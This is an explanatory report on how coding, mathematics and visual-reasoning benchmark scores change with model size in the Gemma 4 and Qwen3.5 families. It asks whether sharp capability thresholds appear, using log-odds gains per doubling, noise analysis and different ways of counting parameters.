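# Capability thresholds for agentic use as language models grow

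## What is a capability threshold, and how would one be seen in a model family?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it produces words likely to follow, and in this way it can answer questions, write proofs and write computer code. Developers usually release such models in families, meaning several models of different sizes under one name and with broadly the same training. The larger members score higher on tests of coding, mathematics and visual reasoning, and they cope better with jobs that take many steps. A capability threshold is a size at which an ability arrives, or at which it becomes good enough to rely on. (Safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out their precautions, use the same phrase for levels of dangerous ability.)

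This report uses separate terms for a capability arriving and a capability being good enough. A *sharp gain* is a rise in success rate between two neighbouring sizes that is much steeper than the rises on either side of it. The *smallest usable size* is the size of the smallest model in a family that reaches the success rate a task requires. Either can occur without the other. As an invented example, suppose a company tries six models from one family on two jobs and needs 75% success on each.

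| Job | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | 12% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| Repairing build scripts | 5% | 6% | 8% | 45% | 50% | 53% |

The smallest usable model size always depends on the success rate someone requires. Success at sorting invoices rises steadily with model size, without a jump, and the smallest usable size is 16B. Success at repairing build scripts jumps between 4B and 8B, but no model in the family is usable for that task. If the company accepts a 40% success rate, the smallest usable size becomes 4B for invoices and 8B for build scripts, with the same models.

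Identifying a sharp gain takes at least four model sizes, because the definition compares one rise with the rises on both sides of it. With exactly four sizes, only the middle rise can qualify. We also can't locate the jump more precisely than the gap between two adjacent models. From the build-script figures, we can tell only that it lies somewhere between 4B and 8B.

### What "size" means

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. "9B" means nine billion of them. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during training the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers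 add parameters and training text, which is one reason a jump in a test score attracts attention.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training a 9B model on ten trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Two models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in training compute if one was trained on many more tokens.

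A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Its size can therefore be measured in total parameters, which the computer has to store, or active parameters, which the model uses for any one token. One model in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share, so only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time.

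After its initial training on general text, a model is good at continuing documents but poor at doing what people ask. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to solve problems and use tools. This stage matters a lot for agents, and expanding it can raise their scores without adding parameters. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's launch post for the Qwen family, attributes the post-training gains over the previous generation mainly to a large expansion of reinforcement-learning tasks and environments.

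In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This uses extra tokens and helps most in mathematics and coding. Scores with thinking on and off are best treated as scores of two different systems.

### What an agent does

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions and tools and runs the loop. Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Qwen model family, offers two such software packages: Qwen-Agent, for building agents, and Qwen Code, a coding agent for the command line.

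A programmer asks an agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates, because its leap-year test fails. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model replies with a short piece of structured text that calls the command tool to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests and adds the output, one failure and a file name, to the conversation. The model then calls the tool for reading files, and the harness adds that file's contents. The function treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. The model writes an edit, the harness applies it, and the model calls the command tool to run the tests again. Two tests now fail because the edit broke a second function that relied on the old behaviour. The model reads and fixes that function, then runs the tests again, and they pass. Its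 last message contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

The fix changed only a few lines but took eight steps, and the agent could have failed at any of them by writing a malformed call, editing the wrong file, misreading the output or announcing success after the first edit. An agent's *step accuracy* is the chance that it carries out one step correctly, and its *horizon length* is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An ordinary coding test only requires a model to write one program in one go. A model can do that well and still go wrong in the longer task when the second test fails.

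### The two families

Most of the evidence on thresholds comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, most obviously because their sizes are public. Closed developers also sell models in a range of sizes (GPT-5 has "mini" and "nano" versions), but the leading ones have no public parameter counts, so their performance can't be plotted against size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a ranking from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. The ranking gives a parameter count for every open model, but only a dash for Claude Fable 5, the closed model in first place.

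Open weights also let outsiders run several sizes under the same conditions. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a study of agents that try to reproduce known security flaws in software, did this with Qwen3.5, the only family in the study with models in all four size classes. However, these open-weight families are some distance behind the frontier. The largest Gemma 4 model was 43rd in the June 2026 Arena ranking, so a threshold found in these families may not occur at the same size in the strongest systems.

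| Family | Member | Parameters | Type | Release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | E2B | 2.3B effective, 5.1B in all | dense | 2 April |
| | E4B | 4.5B effective, 8B in all | dense | 2 April |
| | 12B | 12B | dense | early June |
| | 26B A4B | 25.2B total, 3.8B active | mixture of experts | 2 April |
| | 31B | 30.7B | dense | 2 April |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | as named | dense | 2 March |
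| | 27B | 27B | dense | 24 February |
| | 35B-A3B | 35B total, 3B active | mixture of experts | 24 February |
| | 122B-A10B | 122B total, 10B active | mixture of experts | 24 February |
| | 397B-A17B | 397B total, 17B active | mixture of experts | 16 February |

The "E" in the two smallest Gemma names stands for "effective". These models carry large tables with a small entry for every token at every layer. The computer looks up entries in the tables but does little arithmetic with them, so Google DeepMind leaves the tables out of the headline parameter count. Whether they should count is debatable, and the choice changes the results.

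An ideal experiment would train one design on one set of data at many sizes and change nothing else. Neither family comes close, and Gemma 4 is the worse of the two. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, announced four sizes on 2 April (Willison (2026), in *Gemma 4*), but no 12B model. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) reported its release two months later, on 3 June, and Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* presents it as a bridge between the E4B and the 26B.

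Without the late addition of the 12B, the dense Gemma models would come in only three sizes, too few to show a sharp gain. With it there are four, and only the rise from E4B to 12B can qualify. The design also changes most at that step. The E4B has the lookup tables and the 12B does not. The 12B can take in twice as much text at once, 256,000 tokens against 128,000. The E4B processes images and sound through separate networks, called encoders, before the language model receives them, while Google DeepMind trained the 12B from scratch without encoders and feeds it nearly raw image patches and audio. The 31B goes back to an image encoder, a larger one than the E4B has, and its training data had no audio, unlike that of the three smaller dense models. Google states that the 12B and 31B share the same decoder structure, the part that processes text, so design changes confound the comparison between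 those two less for coding and mathematics than for vision. The technical report gives one cut-off date for the data, January 2025, but no token count for any member, so the amount of text each size was trained on is unknown.

Qwen3.5 is more uniform. The 2B, 9B and 27B all repeat the same pattern of three layers with a less compute-intensive kind of attention followed by one with full attention. They differ mainly in width and depth, with 24 layers in the 2B, 32 in the 9B and 64 in the 27B. Qwen released all eight sizes within about two weeks, according to its release log. Above 27B, every model is a mixture of experts, so size and architecture change together. At the small end, Qwen ships the 2B with thinking mode off and warns that with thinking on, it is more prone to endless loops than the other models, so a low score for the 2B may partly reflect unfinished answers. The dense models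 provide four steps up in size, and two of these, 2B to 4B and 4B to 9B, have further dense models both below and above them.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Ten benchmarks come up repeatedly below. The first five mostly ask for a single answer, and the other five involve tools.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AIME | Solve problems from a US invitational school mathematics exam; each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 |
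| HMMT | Solve problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, held each February and November |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for recent programming-contest problems, new enough that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer university-level questions in many subjects that depend on a chart, diagram or photograph |
| MathVision | Solve competition mathematics problems that come with a figure |
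| tau2-bench | Act as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, following its rules while a simulated customer talks and sometimes acts |
| BFCL | Pick the right function and fill in its arguments correctly; the current version adds longer tasks such as web search |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source Python projects, with the projects' own tests as judge |
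| Terminal-Bench | Finish technical jobs, such as building software or setting up a server, through a command line |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer from screenshots, with mouse and keyboard |

Scores are safer to compare within a family than between families, because developers' test setups can differ. Google DeepMind uses a "Hard" version of Terminal-Bench, while Qwen uses version 2. Qwen also applies corrections to the airline tasks in tau2-bench, and Google DeepMind does not mention doing so. Qwen gives tau2-bench and BFCL results for all eight sizes, but the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench figures on its model cards begin at 27B, so they would not show a jump at a smaller size.

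### Measuring a rise

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing rises. A gain from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while one from 90% to 95% removes half of them. A common remedy is the log-odds. For a success rate *p*,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and it stretches the two ends of the scale, where percentages bunch up. Model sizes have a similar problem, because the steps between members of a family are unequal. From E2B to E4B the effective size roughly doubles; from Qwen3.5 9B to 27B it triples. Dividing by the number of doublings puts the steps on one footing:

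change per doubling = (log-odds of the larger model − log-odds of the smaller) / log₂(larger size / smaller size).

On LiveCodeBench, for instance, Google DeepMind reports 52.0% for the E4B and 72.0% for the 12B, which are log-odds of 0.08 and 0.94. The models have 4.5B and 11.95B parameters, a difference of 1.41 doublings. The log-odds therefore rise by (0.94 − 0.08) / 1.41 = 0.61 per doubling, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

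For the invented company, the measure distinguishes steady improvement on invoices from a sharp gain on build scripts. The invoice scores seem to rise faster in the middle when measured in percentage points, with rises of 11, 17, 20, 17 and 11, but each rise is about 0.8 in log-odds. The build-script scores rise by 2.2 in log-odds from 4B to 8B and by 0.3 or less at every other doubling.

The measure depends on which parameters are counted. Including the E4B's lookup tables raises its size from 4.5B to 8B, and the LiveCodeBench figure from 0.61 to about 1.5 per doubling. The measure is also unstable on small tests when scores are near the ends of the scale. On an exam with thirty questions, one more right answer adds 0.13 to the log-odds at fifteen correct and 0.73 at twenty-eight, and at thirty out of thirty the log-odds are infinite. On multiple-choice tests, guessing earns some marks,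 so a weak model's score starts above zero and the first real improvements look smaller than they are.

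## How do coding and mathematics scores change with model size?

Among the dense Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, coding and competition mathematics scores rise with every step up in size. Mathematics scores rise faster and seem to jump once in each family, between 2B and 4B in Qwen3.5 and between 4.5B and 12B in Gemma 4.

### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind tested the Gemma models in thinking mode on AIME 2026, LiveCodeBench v6 and Codeforces, a programming-contest site that rates its competitors. The figures in brackets are gains over the next smaller model per doubling of effective size, in log-odds for AIME and LiveCodeBench and in rating points for Codeforces.

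| Test | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 37.5% | 42.5% (0.22) | 77.5% (1.09) | 89.2% (0.64) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.0% | 52.0% (0.33) | 72.0% (0.61) | 80.0% (0.32) |
| Codeforces rating | 633 | 940 (317) | 1659 (510) | 2150 (361) |

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one of beating their opponent, anywhere on the scale, so the ratings are already on a log-odds scale and need no conversion.

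In percentage points, the AIME scores rise by 5, 35 and 12 between successive model sizes, which looks like a clear threshold. The middle rise stands out less in log-odds. From the E4B's 42.5% (−0.30) to the 12B's 77.5% (1.24), the log-odds rise by 1.54 over 1.41 doublings in size, or 1.09 per doubling. That is five times the rise per doubling below it but only 1.7 times the one above it. The middle rise is also the largest on both coding tests, at about 1.9 times each of its neighbours on LiveCodeBench and 1.4 to 1.6 times on Codeforces. There is no agreed standard for how much steeper than its neighbours a rise must be to count as sharp. If it must be at least twice as steep as the rise on each side, none of the three tests shows a sharp gain.

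### Qwen3.5

Qwen's scores come from the separate model cards for its 2B, 9B and 27B models. HMMT replaces AIME. OJBench is a harder set of programming-contest problems, and PolyMATH is a multilingual mathematics test. The figures in brackets are again gains in log-odds per doubling.

| Test | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 | – | 22.9% | 74.0% (2.26) | 83.2% (0.47) | 92.0% (0.53) |
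| HMMT November 2025 | – | 19.6% | 76.8% (2.61) | 82.9% (0.33) | 89.8% (0.38) |
| PolyMATH | 8.2% | 26.1% (1.04) | 51.1% (1.08) | 57.3% (0.21) | 71.2% (0.39) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | – | – | 55.8% | 65.6% (0.35) | 80.7% (0.50) |
| OJBench | – | – | 24.1% | 29.2% (0.22) | 40.1% (0.31) |

The rise in HMMT scores from 2B to 4B is far larger than any rise in the Gemma table. The odds of solving a February problem increase nearly tenfold, and the rise is more than four times as steep as either of the rises at larger model sizes.

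The HMMT rise from 2B to 4B still doesn't pass the test for a sharp gain, because the 0.8B has no HMMT score and so there is no earlier rise to compare it with. If the 0.8B solved about 1.5% of the February problems, the rise from 0.8B to 2B would be just as steep as the rise from 2B to 4B, and a model that small could plausibly solve almost none of them.

PolyMATH has scores at all five sizes, and they show no sudden jump. They rise by almost the same amount from 0.8B to 2B as from 2B to 4B, and the gains above 4B are well under half as large. PolyMATH is an imperfect stand-in for HMMT, since a small model may fail a question because of the language it is in. But it suggests that when scores for the smallest models are missing, the upper part of a gradual rise can look like a jump.

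LiveCodeBench doesn't show whether coding scores jump at the same model size, because the 2B model has no score on it. Above 4B, coding scores rise steadily and in much the same way in both families. A line through the Gemma points predicts about 67% for a 9B model and 79% for a 27B model, and Qwen's models of those sizes score 65.6% and 80.7%. The two developers may have used different sets of problems, so some of that agreement could be chance.

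### Could the leaps be noise?

AIME has only 30 problems. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is at most

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which near 50% with 30 problems comes to about 9 percentage points. The 5-point difference between the E2B and the E4B is therefore well within the noise. The 35-point difference between the E4B and the 12B isn't, and there is no serious doubt that the 12B is better at mathematics.

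Identifying a sharp gain requires comparing slopes, which are noisier than scores. Propagating the error in the scores gives AIME gains per doubling of 0.22 ± 0.55, 1.09 ± 0.41 and 0.64 ± 0.54. The middle gain exceeds the upper one by 0.45, but the standard error of that difference is 0.8, so the AIME scores are too noisy to distinguish a sharp gain from steady improvement.

These errors are upper limits. All of Google DeepMind's AIME scores are whole multiples of 1/120, which suggests that each model attempted each problem four times. Repeated attempts reduce the error from a model's luck on each problem, but not the error from the choice of problems. At best they would halve the errors, and the middle gain would still be only about one standard error above the upper one. The comparison is somewhat safer than the calculation implies, because the models took the same exam and an unusually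 hard year would lower all their scores. Pooling two years of exams still leaves wide intervals. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of how further training can damage a reasoning model, used 59 problems from 2025 and 2026 with four attempts at each. Its intervals were 13 to 16 points either way, and it treated its AIME results as descriptive only.

A simpler check is to draw a straight line in log-odds from the E2B to the 31B. The line rises by 0.70 per doubling of model size and predicts 54% for the E4B and 76% for the 12B. The 12B is almost exactly on the line. The apparent leap comes entirely from the E4B, which scores about 12 points below the line, or three to four problems out of thirty.

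The company Zyphra has apparently run its own test of the E4B. Its *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares ZAYA1-8B with the E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and an older Qwen model. Zyphra runs competing models in its own harness where it can, and averages 64 attempts at each mathematics problem. *Mathematics on AIME 26*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists AIME 2026 scores for the same four models, with the E4B at 50.3%. Replacing Google DeepMind's 42.5% with that figure changes the three gains to 0.54, 0.87 and 0.64. The new gains are only a rough guide because they mix two test setups. Still, the leap mostly disappears when one model's score changes by 8 points, so it is weak evidence for a threshold.

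Under the same analysis, Qwen still gains more from 2B to 4B than from 4B to 9B. Averaged over the two HMMT exams, which have 30 problems each, the difference is about 2.0 per doubling of model size, with a standard error of 0.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Leaked problems could also have exaggerated the leap. The February 2025 exam was a year old when Qwen3.5 came out, so its problems may have been in the training data, and the 4B may have memorised more of them than the 2B. But the leap is slightly larger on the November exam, which was only about three months old. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for inflated AIME 2025 scores among leading models and found no clear evidence of any.

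### Counting Gemma's parameters

The gains per doubling in the Gemma table use effective sizes, which leave out the lookup tables in E2B and E4B. Including those tables shrinks the step from E4B to 12B from 1.41 doublings to 0.58. The AIME gains then become 0.32, 2.66 and 0.64, and the LiveCodeBench gains become 0.49, 1.49 and 0.32. With these sizes, both benchmarks easily meet the criterion for a sharp gain.

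| Parameters counted | AIME gain, E2B to E4B | E4B to 12B | 12B to 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.22 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| All, with lookup tables | 0.32 | 2.66 | 0.64 |
| Only those used in matrix multiplication | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0.61 |

The last row uses Google DeepMind's breakdown of each model, which lists 1.87B, 3.94B, 10.89B and 29.29B parameters in the matrix multiplications that account for most of the computation. These figures are close to the effective counts. The effective count seems the better choice for a question about reasoning, because an entry in a lookup table depends only on the token and the layer, and can't by itself combine one part of a problem with another. Someone who cares about how much memory a model needs has good reason to prefer the full count, and would find a threshold between the E4B and the 12B that doesn't appear with the effective count.

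The 12B is also built differently from the others and came out two months later, but its scores don't stand out on every test, as they should if it were simply a better model. The middle of the three gains is the smallest on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (0.43, 0.28 and 0.39), and on Big Bench Extra Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.59, 0.58 and 0.70). It is the largest on SciCode, which consists of programming tasks from scientific research (0.18, 0.47 and 0.15), and on IFBench, which checks whether an answer follows precise instructions (0.26, 0.91 and 0.08).

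The 12B stands out in mathematics, programming and following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning often concentrates on tasks like these because a program can check the result. The 12B may have had a later or stronger round of post-training than the E4B, or a model may need to be a certain size to benefit from such training. Both explanations are conjectures, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish between them.

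### Could thinking loops explain Qwen's leap?

Qwen warns that its 2B model can get stuck in endless loops. These loops could lower the model's score and make the gain from 2B to 4B look larger than it is.

Qwen gives no rate for the loops, but we can work out how common they would have to be to explain the 2B's low score. If the 2B were in line with the larger models, with a gain of about 0.5 per doubling between 2B and 4B, it would score about 63% on the February exam, but it scored 22.9%. Loops would have to spoil almost two thirds of its attempts to account for the whole difference, and more than half even to bring the gain down to 1.0 per doubling.

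The loops must be much less common on easier questions. Turning thinking on raises the 2B's MMLU-Pro score from 55.3% to 66.5%, which would be very hard if it failed to answer most questions. HMMT problems require much longer reasoning, so loops have more chance to start, and they may well account for part of the leap. They look like a more serious problem for the 0.8B. In thinking mode it scores 11.9% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where blind guessing would score about 25%. Many of its answers must be missing or unreadable. An HMMT score for the 0.8B might therefore be a poor measure of its mathematical ability, which makes the missing rise below 2B harder to estimate.

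The same model card shows a similar leap in the previous generation, but much of it probably comes from training. Qwen3-1.7B scores 10.2% on the February exam and Qwen3-4B-2507 scores 57.5%, a gain of about 2.0 in log-odds per doubling of parameters. The 1.7B is the original release, while the 4B is a later version with extra training for reasoning. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of difficult mathematics compiled by mathematicians, suggests how much that training helps. The later 4B solves 63.3% of the problems in its easier part, while the original Qwen3-8B, with twice the parameters, solves 60.7%.

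### Why mathematics might leap more than coding

The usual explanation is that a competition problem needs a long chain of reasoning and has a single final answer, so a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. If a solution takes twenty steps, a model that gets each step right 93% of the time would solve about 23% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time would solve about 74%. Those results are close to the HMMT scores of the 2B and the 4B, though the difference per step is only 5.5 percentage points. This calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured the step accuracy of these models on HMMT, and models also notice some of their mistakes and go back to fix them.

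Some evidence suggests that larger models owe much of their advantage to written reasoning. *S0 Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new tasks, tested Qwen3.5 models with their written reasoning suppressed. The 9B model scored 32.1%, below the 4B model's 48.8%. The paper's explanation is that losing the chain of reasoning hurts the larger model more.

Grading on a single final answer is a weaker explanation for why mathematics scores change differently from coding scores, because a LiveCodeBench program that fails one test also fails the whole problem. The spread of difficulty may matter more. If a test mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, a better model solves a few more at a time and the average rises slowly. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a model that becomes good enough to solve one can soon solve many, and the average rises quickly. LiveCodeBench includes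 both easy and hard problems, while HMMT problems may be more alike in difficulty for these models. This is also a conjecture, but scores for each problem at each model size would be enough to test it.

In Gemma 4, the mathematics and coding curves differ mostly in steepness. From the E2B to the 31B, AIME rises by an average of 0.70 per doubling in model size and LiveCodeBench by 0.44, and both rise most at the same point in the size range.

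Mathematics scores also depend much more on the model family than coding scores do. On Wizwand's list, Qwen3.5-4B scores 84.5% on AIME 2026 against the E4B's 50.3%, although their headline sizes are almost the same. On LiveCodeBench, the same two models score 55.8% and 52.0% by their developers' own figures. The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap in mathematics, so it is unlikely that language models in general become good at competition problems at one particular size. In an older and more extreme comparison, the Gemma 4 E2B scores 37.5% on AIME with thinking on, while Gemma 3 27B, a model from the previous generation with more than ten times its effective size, scores 20.8% without thinking.

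### Where the curves flatten

Above about 27B the gains nearly stop on several tests. The figures in this table come from Qwen.

| Test | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 89.8% | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.7% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| OJBench | 40.1% | 36.0% | 39.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1899 | 2028 | 2100 |

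The 27B and the 122B-A10B score about the same on both HMMT exams, differing by less than one fifth of a problem. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of size, because the 122B-A10B has only 10B active parameters, compared with 27B in the dense model. The 35B-A3B and the 122B-A10B are a better pair, since they are the same type of model and differ by a factor of about three and a half in both total and active parameters. Between them, HMMT February rises by 0.15 per doubling and LiveCodeBench by 0.13, roughly a quarter of the gains from 9B to 27B.

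Math scores level off among larger models partly because the exams have too few hard problems. A model that solves 92% of an exam has only two or three problems left to gain, and those may be ones that no model in the family can solve. In Gemma 4, for example, AIME no longer captures the gap between the 26B A4B and the 31B. They score 88.3% and 89.2%, a difference of one correct answer in 120 attempts. On Codeforces, where ratings have no such ceiling, they are 432 points apart, which corresponds to odds of about twelve to one that the higher-rated model would beat the other.

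OJBench doesn't fit that explanation, because the 122B-A10B does no better than the 27B even though a score of 40% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Which of the two is better at coding depends on the test, since the 122B-A10B leads the 27B by 201 points on Codeforces but trails it on LiveCodeBench. Qwen uses its own set of Codeforces problems, so its ratings shouldn't be compared with Gemma's.

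### Size sweeps by outside researchers

*Soohak* comes closest to an independent, controlled comparison of model sizes. It tests the original Qwen3 models at five sizes on the same problems and counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Part of the benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 35.8% | 46.3% (0.29) | 60.7% (0.26) | 66.4% (0.31) | 70.8% (0.17) |
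| Harder problems | 2.9% | 5.6% (0.45) | 8.8% (0.22) | 12.1% (0.43) | 15.3% (0.23) |

On the easier problems, the gains per doubling are almost constant up to 14B. The sweep has no original 4B model, so a jump between 1.7B and 4B can't be separated from the rest of the rise to 8B. But the total rise from 1.7B to 8B is only 0.58 in log-odds, about a quarter of what Qwen3.5 gains on HMMT from 2B to 4B alone. Allowing three attempts helps weak models more than strong ones, which may smooth the curve a little.

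A limit on answer length can make a model look less capable than it is, as with the later Qwen3 models in *Soohak*. The 235B-A22B solved 67.7% of the easier problems, while the smaller 30B-A3B solved 71.2%. The larger model's score rose to 70.2% when it had room for 81,920 tokens, and *Soohak* suggests that it had been running out of space.

*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models to save memory, tests uncompressed Qwen3 models as a baseline, all in the same harness. The 1.7B, 8B and 14B models score 41.4%, 71.2% and 73.6% on AIME. Three sizes are too few to reveal a sharp gain. The apparent threshold also depends on the competition, since the 1.7B solves two fifths of the AIME problems here but only a tenth of HMMT February in Qwen's own table. On HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, the three models score 41.5%, 63.4% and 57.3%, so the 14B does worse than the 8B.

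Zhang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. They used training compute in place of size and estimated the score that only the best 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. The curve that they fitted to this upper edge was

score = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*)),

where *z* is the logarithm of the training compute and the other letters are constants found from the data. When *y*₀ is 0 and *L* is 1, this is a straight line in log-odds, with the same gain at every doubling. They also tried a more flexible curve, which could have turned steeply upward wherever the data required. When they tested both on models released in the following period, the flexible curve did no better than the simple one.

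That is good evidence against a leap at the same amount of compute in every family. It is weaker evidence against leaps within a family, because pooling thousands of models would make a jump at 3B in one family and at 8B in another look like a smooth slope. On the mathematics benchmark, which consists of hard competition problems, newer models did better than the curve for earlier ones predicted, so any size threshold for competence in mathematics will probably be lower in the next generation.

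A newer family with many sizes could show whether Qwen3.5's leap recurs. Qwen (2026) lists only two open sizes each for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, and even the smallest, at 27B, is larger than the sizes in question. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) describes Olmicro, a new family of small models from the research institute Ai2, but these are base models, which haven't had the post-training that seems to matter so much for mathematics.

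## How does visual reasoning change with model size?

A model that answers questions about pictures can fail at perception or at reasoning. Suppose it is given a bar chart of a company's profits and asked in which year they grew fastest. The model has to read the height of each bar, which is perception, and then compare the differences between neighbouring bars, which is reasoning. If it gets the question wrong, we can't tell from the answer alone which step failed.

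Scores on MMMU-Pro, a broad test of both perception and reasoning, rise more smoothly with model size than scores in competition mathematics. Results vary much more among tests that depend mostly on perception. A 4B model nearly solves some of them, while every Qwen3.5 model up to 122B does poorly on others.

### How an image enters a language model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so to process a picture it needs lists of the same length that represent parts of the picture. Most models get these from a vision encoder, a separate network trained on images. The encoders in Gemma 4 cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, relate the squares to one another, and merge each three-by-three block into one image token. The language model then processes the image tokens along with the question's words. According to Google DeepMind, the E2B and E4B have encoders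 of 150 million parameters, and the 31B has one of 550 million.

The user sets the maximum number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120. Each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, so 1,120 tokens cover about 2.6 million pixels, enough for a full-HD screenshot at its original size. With a limit of 280, the software shrinks the same screenshot to little more than half its width and height. Small print may then be unreadable, and more reasoning can't recover it.

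Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It multiplies the 6,912 colour values in each 48-by-48-pixel patch by a single matrix of 35 million parameters, adds the patch's position and passes the result to the language model, which has to learn to interpret images itself. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names the 12B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and images without encoders.

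Leaving out the visual encoder raises a model's loss on images most when training is short. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched sets of 11 mixture-of-experts models with and without an encoder, from 1.1B to 44B total parameters. The two designs did equally well on text. On images, the encoder-free models had a higher loss at every training budget tested, but their loss fell faster as the budget grew. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, beyond the range measured. A 12B model would reach that point after roughly 85 billion tokens of image-and-text training, which is little by current standards. The crossing comes later for models trained on more data than is optimal for their size, as small models usually are, and much later for screenshots, text recognition and captions than for science questions.

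In the same experiments, the encoder-free models' loss on images fell slowly during training, then dropped sharply. In the 8B model, the share of attention that one layer gave to image tokens rose from 22% to 65% during the drop. The researchers hypothesize that the model ignores image tokens until they become informative, then learns quickly once it starts using them. The best-sized model at every budget had already passed the drop, so comparing finished models of different sizes wouldn't show it.

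### MMMU-Pro and MathVision

All scores in the next two tables are for thinking mode. The figures in brackets are again gains in log-odds per doubling of size, based on effective sizes for the small Gemma models. Qwen reported the Qwen3.5 scores itself.

| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 31.2% | 50.3% (0.61) | 66.3% (0.66) | 70.1% (0.15) | 75.0% (0.16) |
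| MathVision | – | – | 74.6% | 78.9% (0.21) | 86.0% (0.31) |

| Gemma 4 | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 44.2% | 52.6% (0.35) | 69.1% (0.50) | 76.9% (0.29) |
| MathVision | 52.4% | 59.5% (0.30) | 79.7% (0.70) | 85.6% (0.30) |

Neither family has a sharp gain on MMMU-Pro. In Qwen3.5, the rise from 2B to 4B is 0.66 per doubling, compared with more than 2 on both HMMT exams, and the rise below 2B is almost as steep. Above 4B, the gains fall to about a quarter of their earlier size. Scores on PolyMATH, the multilingual mathematics test, follow the same pattern, with larger gains. In Gemma 4, a straight line in log-odds from the E2B to the 31B predicts 53.5% for the E4B and 66.4% for the 12B, within three points of their actual scores. On AIME, the E4B scored 12 points below such a line.

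An independent test supports Qwen's figures at 4B and 9B. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports MMMU-Pro scores of 65.4% and 69.2%, each about one point below Qwen's. Its score for the 0.8B model is 25.8%, more than five points below Qwen's. With that lower score, the rise from 0.8B to 2B would be steeper than the rise from 2B to 4B, which makes a jump at 4B even less likely.

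MMMU-Pro probably has a smoother curve because its questions vary widely in difficulty, the same reason suggested for LiveCodeBench. MathVision is closer to a mathematics exam, and its curve is closer to AIME's. In Gemma 4, its middle gain is 2.3 times as large as the gain on either side, so it narrowly passes the twice-as-steep test that AIME failed. When Google DeepMind ran MathVision with 280 image tokens instead of 1,120, the three gains were 0.26, 0.58 and 0.31, which falls just short of passing.

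The missing encoder probably did not cause the 12B's good result, because removing an encoder should make a model worse at vision, if it has any effect. The 12B also stands out on mathematics tests without images, so the good result probably comes from better mathematical reasoning.

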